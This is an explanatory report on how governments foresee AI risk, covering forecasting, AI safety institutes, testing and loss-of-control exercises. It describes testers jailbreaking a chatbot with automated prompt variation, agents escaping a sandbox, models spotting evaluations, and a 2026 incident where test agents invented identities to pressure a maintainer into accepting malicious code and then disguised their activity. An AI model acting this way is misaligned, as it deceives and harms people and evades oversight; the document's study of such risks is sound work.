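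Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years in 2020 to under ten by 2025. The expected wait would not fall like that if the yearly chance of general AI arriving were constant, so the forecasters must have learned something they had not allowed for, though their new forecast could still be wrong.

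*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. When the project graded its 2025 predictions early the next year, it found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of its qualitative predictions had held up. The scenario has AI systems surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028. A one-year delay would matter little to a government that needs five years to prepare.

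### What the sceptics argue

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that work differently. He also argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. This is a good answer to Butler but a weaker one to Omohundro, because the only goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to win at chess.

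The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models remain unreliable outside the patterns in their training data, and that making them bigger brings diminishing returns. He still wants strict regulation, because unreliable systems can do a lot of damage. If he is right, the early writers prepared people for the wrong kind of system, since they mostly described competent systems with bad goals.

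The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has argued since 2014 that each improvement in intelligence will be harder than the last, which would prevent Good's explosion. A simple model shows what is in dispute. Let I be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵃ

If a is 1, growth is exponential, and I is about 22,000 after ten units of time. If a is 2, I becomes infinite after one unit, an explosion in the strict sense. If a is 0.5, I = (1 + t/2)², which is only 36 after ten units. Naam in effect argues that a is below 1. Good never estimated a, and nobody has measured it well since, partly because people still do much of the work of improving AI.

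### Warnings that drew people into building

Imagining a fox would not lead a bettong to bring foxes to Australia, but people who imagine a dangerous machine may decide to build it, because the idea excites them or because they want to do so before someone worse does.

Good saw that an ultraintelligent machine might be hard to control, yet the opening sentence of the same paper says that "the survival of man depends on" building one early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat traces this hope to the war, when Good helped run early electronic computers that broke German codes. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In an unpublished biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. His earlier optimism had come from experience that he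 later judged to be a poor guide.

The founders of today's AI companies knew these warnings well. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the next year that AI was the greatest risk of the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. In an email that May, later made public through a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others in December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, by interesting many people in it,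 helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's email follows reasoning that Vinge set out in 1993. Vinge wrote that even if every government feared the new machines, a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. This reasoning is hard to fault for a group that really is more careful than its rivals, but several groups can reason this way at once. If five companies each join the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over concerns about safety and started another AI company in 2021.

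It is uncertain how much difference the warnings made. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky was partly a jibe at a critic. Neural networks had begun winning image-recognition contests by 2012, and Google had commercial reasons to invest regardless of Bostrom's warnings. The warnings probably affected who built the systems and perhaps brought some of the work forward by a few years. They also drew money and people into safety research, including a $10 million donation from Musk in 2015, so it isn't clear whether their overall effect was harmful.

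### How far people pictured the threat

People could anticipate how AI might be dangerous before they had experienced it, but they were much less able to anticipate the form and timing of the danger. Omohundro reasoned from a robot's goals, with no example to copy, that it would try to get past its barriers. Like other imagined threats, those in writing on AI risk were built from familiar ideas. Butler borrowed from Darwin, Wiener from fairy tales and the history of slavery, and Omohundro from economics. They left out developments that had no counterpart in those sources, such as language models and companies in a hurry to connect them to the internet, although Vinge's remarks on competition came close.

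This record looks somewhat better in hindsight than it should. People still read Butler and Turing because computers became powerful, and nobody keeps an equally careful list of writers who warned of machines that never came. A vague prediction is also easier to match with events than a precise one. Omohundro's prediction is the most impressive because he named particular acts and said why they would occur.

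The premise is that people can both imagine a threat and rehearse a response. These writers imagined threats but, apart from Wiener's remarks on war games, offered few responses to rehearse. But OpenAI ran its agents in an environment meant to have no internet access, so its engineers had at least allowed for an agent that might reach beyond its task. According to DT Next, the agents got out through vulnerabilities the engineers had not spotted.

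## AI safety institutes as early detection

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain announced the first one in November 2023, before any AI system had caused a large disaster, and at least eight other countries have since set up similar bodies. These institutes are strong evidence that governments will pay to prepare for a harm they have not yet suffered.

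According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a profile that first ran in the New York Times, the British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recalls that the pace of development had surprised even them. Officials therefore had a warning from the people building the systems and did not have to recognise the danger on their own. The release of ChatGPT had shown the public what the technology could do without anyone having to be hurt first. It was arguably still a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since he includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm.

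The government has put £360 million (about $480 million) into the institute, more than NASA spent on DART. About 100 people work there, many of them from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Some gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for salaries of at most £145,000.

### From model access to published result

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

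The institute's staff test hacking ability on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. They give an AI agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work through many steps alone. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests, but they let the institute switch these off to measure the most a model can do. One challenge is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

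The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. It found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). By 16 April the government had written to British business leaders about the danger.

Other staff try to get around models' safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts until it gave a recipe. The institute passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. DSIT, the government department then responsible for the institute, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time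 the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Trends in hacking ability

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered two years of testing. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months.

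That estimate soon looked too slow. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the doubling time is eight months, the length of task a model can manage grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. If it is five months, the factor is about 5.3. A model that can manage a one-hour task today would manage an eight-hour task after two years on the slower trend and a task of about 28 hours on the faster one. An official who planned around the December figure would have been well behind within a year.

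DeLeo thinks governments can act on indicators like these before a disaster. However, the indicators measure performance on test tasks, and real networks may have defenders who respond.

The December report also covered the abilities a model would need to act on its own. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute saw early signs of these abilities, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute recommended tracking such behaviour sooner rather than later.

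### The 122 test runs

Seven months later, the institute's own agents did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. Staff had given the agents open internet access to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters.

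On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code for a real open-source software project. It had researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The volunteer rejected the code. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute published its account a week later.

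It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Crawley and Tanaka had suggested, based on their model, that testers could miss a danger that appears only when agents cooperate. Here the testers saw cooperation, although they had not set out to test for it.

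The institute had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it had to exceed the task's scope to solve it. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed. Staff could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only alert individuals had prevented it.

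The institute exists to find this behaviour, and it did so before such models were in wide use, but its staff had not foreseen it. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. They also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. This is close to what Hendrycks's argument implies, since the institute had learned to handle one generation of agents and was partly naive toward the next. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, but this was too recent, or seemed too different, to change how the institute ran its test.

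Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, agrees that monitoring should have been running but calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks people are too surprised, because the testers asked a system to hack and it hacked. The instruction to hack explains the attempts to break into software better than it explains the invented identities. The institute now plans tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

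### The letter of November 2026

The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, was written by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

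This is an official warning about loss of control, made before the harm by the people in government best placed to know. It is much less specific than the asteroid network's notice about 2024 YR4, which gave a date and a probability of 1.3%. De Zoete and Burnikell had nothing like an orbit to calculate from, and their warning will be harder to check afterwards.

Burnham acted on it at once. On 30 November he had the institute publish the letter, and told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the rest of his response. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Britain holds the G20 presidency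 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- people can direct AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before, and planned to call OpenAI's.

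In the same announcement he responded to a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI tools, that had forced parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week. He ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences, and promised to amend a bill on cyber security. The attack led to immediate inspections, while the letter led to a committee and a diplomatic goal. This contrast fits Birkland's account of how governments respond to events, but it doesn't prove that Burnham took the attack more seriously, because a government can inspect its own computers more easily than it can negotiate with other countries.

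The Compact is due at a summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will be about five times as long by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit.

### Access, power and recognition

The institute can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access first, although it had let similar American organisations test the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models.

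Anthropic has not explained its decision. It came four weeks after the institute published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5, but no evidence connects the two. American policy is another possible explanation, since the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June. Even so, a tester that relies on goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. When Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked about the withheld model in Parliament, Burnham answered that AI could be both a risk to national security and a source of solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A government spokesperson added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

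Even with access, the institute cannot stop a release because it has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. The Labour Party's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) complained that the government had introduced no such bill more than a year later, and proposed that the institute become the regulator. Burnham's announcement did not include a bill either.

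The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Testers could miss misbehaviour if a model that expects punishment hides what it would do outside the test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They could also see misbehaviour that would not occur in real use, because a model that thinks everything around it is fictional might do things it would not do to real people. This is one possible reading of the July incident. The institute studies whether models recognise tests, but until it can detect this reliably, a test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence than one that does.

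The institute also shares some research only with certain agencies and companies, so much of what it learns never reaches the public or Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee, complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away.

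### The American centre

The United States created its AI Safety Institute under President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in CDO Magazine, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw mainly continuity, since the core mission survived with support from both parties. In the autumn of 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting the president's preferred term for AI.

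Its remit has changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks it with making voluntary testing agreements with companies, assessing foreign systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cyber security, biological security and chemical weapons. A laboratory test can demonstrate a risk before it has harmed anyone, so this wording still allows some foresight, but it gives less encouragement to work on loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate.

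Britain also renamed its institute, from Safety to Security, in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech but would otherwise carry on as before. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the change as a turn toward defence and national security. The British institute has kept its researchers and budget through the change, while the American institute has had a much harder time.

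The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). A government loan adds about $5 million this year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, has a bill that would provide $20 million, but he told a hearing that the centre would probably need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

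The centre has problems besides money. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But in April the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In June an executive order gave the classified testing of models' hacking ability to the Treasury and two security agencies, and the administration told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), a Republican senator asks for that instruction to be reversed. Publication does not seem to have stopped entirely, since NIST's page lists an assessment of a Chinese model released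 later that month.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that politicians will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money, and both could happen.

### The international network

In 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members met in Seoul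 in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document on good testing practice.

When institutes share methods, one institute's discovery can improve another's tests, so governments learn vicariously from each other. Australia opened an institute after a visit from Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer. But the network works on measurement, and membership does not give an institute access to models that developers withhold. China and India have similar bodies but are not members, so the network's members might be late to learn of a danger that appeared first in a Chinese model.

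### What testing can remove, and what governments do with it

Institutes can do most about level 1 naivety, where nobody recognises the threat. They can help only with the models they receive and the behaviour they look for, though in July 2026 one institute also noticed behaviour it was not looking for. Institutes' safeguard tests also help with level 2 by showing developers when a response that looked suitable doesn't work, so they can improve it. Institutes can do little about level 3, where a threat is too fast or too strong for even the right response, because better measurement then helps only by giving people more time.

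In the invented example of an institution that must pass five steps, certainty about the threat raised the chance of protection only from 0.14 to 0.15. Suppose an institute's evidence also raises the chance that leaders prioritize the threat and the chance that the response suits it, each from 0.6 to 0.8. The chance of protection is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.27. Nearly all of the gain comes from what other people do with the findings.

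The institutes' record is mixed. Critics say that they detect dangers but cannot act on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes this criticism of the American centre, which neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to. The British institute has no more legal power, but Transformer credits it with more influence in government, and notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list several weaknesses it found.

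| What the testers found | What people did | Was the action binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ways around safeguards, since 2023 | Developers repaired many of them | No |
| Mythos's hacking ability, April 2026 | The British government wrote to business leaders | No |
| Capabilities of Mythos and Fable, tested by the American centre, June 2026 | The United States restricted exports, mostly for other reasons | Yes |
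| Unsanctioned actions in 10 test runs, July 2026 | The institute changed its own tests, and GitHub helped to remove what the agents had left | Only on the institute |
| Capabilities may outpace oversight, November 2026 | Burnham formed a Cabinet committee and proposed the Compact | No |

Of the cases in this list, the testers had the least influence on the government's only binding action against a developer. According to Transformer, the American centre tested the model days before the export restrictions, but the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders.

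The evidence shaped decisions, and did so quickly when acting was easy or when the developer wanted the flaw repaired anyway. It has not yet led a government to stop a company from doing something profitable. This resembles the American response to nanotechnology, in which the government funded research in advance and left companies largely alone. But the British institute is only three years old, and its strongest warning reached the prime minister at the end of November 2026. Burnham could still turn his guardrails into law. One obstacle is that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's report of Burnham's speech.

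## Scenario planning and exercises for AI emergencies

Testing can show officials what a model is able to do, but they still have to work out how they would respond. Organisations practise such decisions in two main ways. In scenario planning, they describe several possible futures and ask which of their plans would work in each. In a tabletop exercise, people take roles and talk through their response to an invented emergency, which a facilitator reveals in stages.

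Scenario planning and exercises differ from forecasting. A forecaster says how likely an event is, and anyone can check the answer later. A scenario planner might describe one future in which AI agents stay unreliable and another in which they run most of the banking system within two years, then look for measures that would help in both, without saying which is more likely. *AI 2027* falls somewhere between forecasting and scenario planning, since it tells a single story with dates, and its authors later graded their own predictions.

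### Whether scenario planning improves judgement

Supporters of scenario planning often cite Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, so managers had thought about an oil crisis before the one in 1973. This is a single success, and the best-known account of it is by Pierre Wack, who led the planning.

The research since then is thin. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most writers on scenario planning explain the method and assert that it works, but rarely show how a particular step leads to a particular result. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluations and called for a broader evidence base. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still consider the method critical for strategists in uncertain times. One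 of them, Paul Schoemaker, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004, according to *Scenario Planning (2x2)*, Product on Purpose's guide for product managers.

The few controlled studies of scenario planning have produced mixed results. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found, in an experiment with 252 management students, that it reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, had earlier asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They came to think that too many of the scenarios were likely, and the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%. Scenarios may therefore help people consider more than one future but lead them to overestimate how likely each one is. That could help an agency notice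 a new threat, but it would be a poor guide to which threats to fund.

### Whether exercises prepare people

Emergency exercises are meant to teach staff the plan through practice and show organisers what it lacks, according to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*. Tabletop exercises are the easiest kind to run, and experts recommend holding them before drills with real vehicles and equipment.

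Researchers mostly study one exercise at a time. Ten of the 15 articles in the rapid review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* describe a single exercise. In one of the more careful evaluations, of a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children, researchers used independent observers and surveyed participants before and after the exercise and again one and six months later. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes other evaluations that used knowledge tests, performance checklists and interviews.

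These methods measure what people learned and how confident they felt, which may not predict how they will perform in an emergency. Conservationists who trained prey with stuffed predators had the same problem, because they usually checked the animals' behaviour but seldom their survival. Participants' opinions are not always flattering, though. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated the exercises lowest at identifying important gaps, which is one of the two main purposes of exercises.

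### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and AI companies. In each round they choose research to pursue and policies to adopt, and they can negotiate or act in secret. Facilitators decide what happens as a result.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. Teams often reached international agreements but found it hard to make them last. Cyber security mattered a great deal, because a team could overturn a rival's lead by stealing its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

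The game's designers helped run and interpret it, and players can only respond to the incentives in the rules, so if the rules reward speed, most teams will race. The 43 games are therefore better evidence of how people behave in a race than of whether the real world is in one. They also provide more evidence about avoiding an emergency than about handling one.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises that begin at the start of the emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months in 2025. Players spend two hours as the president's senior security advisers and need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

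In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and taken control of factories, and they do not communicate.

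Players found that almost everything in the first turn depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

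Invented numbers show when it is worth identifying the attacker first. Suppose a response designed for one attacker works 80% of the time against that attacker and 10% of the time against any other, while a no-regret response works 45% of the time against all of them. If officials identify the attacker correctly with probability a, the targeted response works with probability

0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a

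This exceeds 0.45 only if a is above 0.5, so officials who are right less than half the time should start with the no-regret measures. They could do both, but they would have to do one first, and in the scenario they had only days.

In the second turn, players wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run, players said the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but said the United States had not done the thinking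 or built the capabilities for one.

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the exercise is better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of what a government would do.

RAND has repeated the format many times with other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI and started a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploited American anger about AI, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Those games ended with calls for playbooks, faster attribution and clearer authority, much as the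 rogue-agent exercises had. But RAND's note-takers listen specifically for missing playbooks and capabilities, so the method accounts for some of this agreement.

Smith and colleagues think that the effects of artificial general intelligence are too uncertain for the American government to deal with mainly through laws and policies made in advance, and that policy will more likely develop through crises. They aim to have plans ready when a crisis comes, and do not expect the exercises to replace learning from harm. This matches the weakest of the three conclusions about foresight, that it only speeds up the learning that follows the first harm.

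### Exercises that governments have run

The US government held its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. They spent four hours working through a cyber security incident involving an AI-enabled system, concentrating on how they would share information and work together. CISA held a second exercise that September and in January 2025 published a playbook, a voluntary guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The playbook has no procedure for recovering control of an agent that acts against its operators.

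Canada came closer to the wider question in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

No government appears to have announced its own exercise on loss of control of AI in 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* describes 26 games on the subject that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, but RAND paid for them from its own income and gifts. Governments may rehearse in secret, as they do for nuclear war.

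International exercises are rarer still. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a Chinese-led group of experts, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that seven had fairly stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. It scored these activities together, so fewer than seven may hold joint exercises.

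Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also begun privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications or power, according to Axios reporting that Tom's Hardware relayed in October 2026 in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. One subject is how to educate Congress after a major incident. The companies apparently expect legislators to become interested only then, as Birkland's theory would suggest.

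### Plans for loss of control

Researchers have written several emergency plans for loss of control, most of them since 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on preparing organisations, for example by protecting models from theft and strengthening companies' safety cultures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) sorts incidents by severity and duration. It recommends limiting where companies deploy AI systems, what tools the systems have and what they may do without permission.

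The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a proposal from February 2026, sets out five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of loss of control. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 they also appear occasionally in systems people use. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this scale badly, because the agents were in a controlled test but the company they attacked was real.

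Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers the response in the most detail. He defines loss of control more narrowly than is common, including only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and he divides the costly cases into two types.

- In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately resists control. Officials would respond in steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and data centres and, in the worst case, the power supply.
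- In an accidental case, systems interact too fast for people to supervise, or people come to depend on them too much to switch them off. Here he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that stop trading when share prices fall too fast.

After stopping an incident, people would still have to remove the threat before switching anything back on, because an adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Otherwise, the incident could start again.

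Gruetzemacher thinks that governments and companies could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas the harsher steps need national-security authorisation. He also argues that spending on backup systems makes the plan easier to use, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if hospitals and food supplies could survive it. Circuit-breakers fit his example of over-dependence less well, because a stock exchange can halt trading at a set price, but there is no comparable threshold for when a society has become too dependent on AI.

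No government has publicly adopted a plan specific to loss of control. China has perhaps come closest. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A national standards committee later added preventing loss of control to its principles for AI. Chinese law already assigns responsibilities in emergencies and lets officials mobilise resources quickly, so a detailed plan for loss of control, if China adopted one, would fit into a working system.

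In February 2026, an MP asked the British government how it coordinated preparedness across departments for loss of control of AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no plan, exercise or lead department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (summarised in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In the European Union, a code of practice for the most capable models treats loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and reduce. The code leaves open what governments would do if the companies failed to do so.

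### Rehearsing the wrong threat

Exercises might help even when the real emergency differs from the rehearsed one. Countries that had held exercises with their neighbours reported that this improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. Planners had mostly feared H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. H1N1 came from pigs and was far milder, but officials who had practised together would still have known whom to call across the border. However, this evidence comes from the countries' own reports, and both threats were flu.

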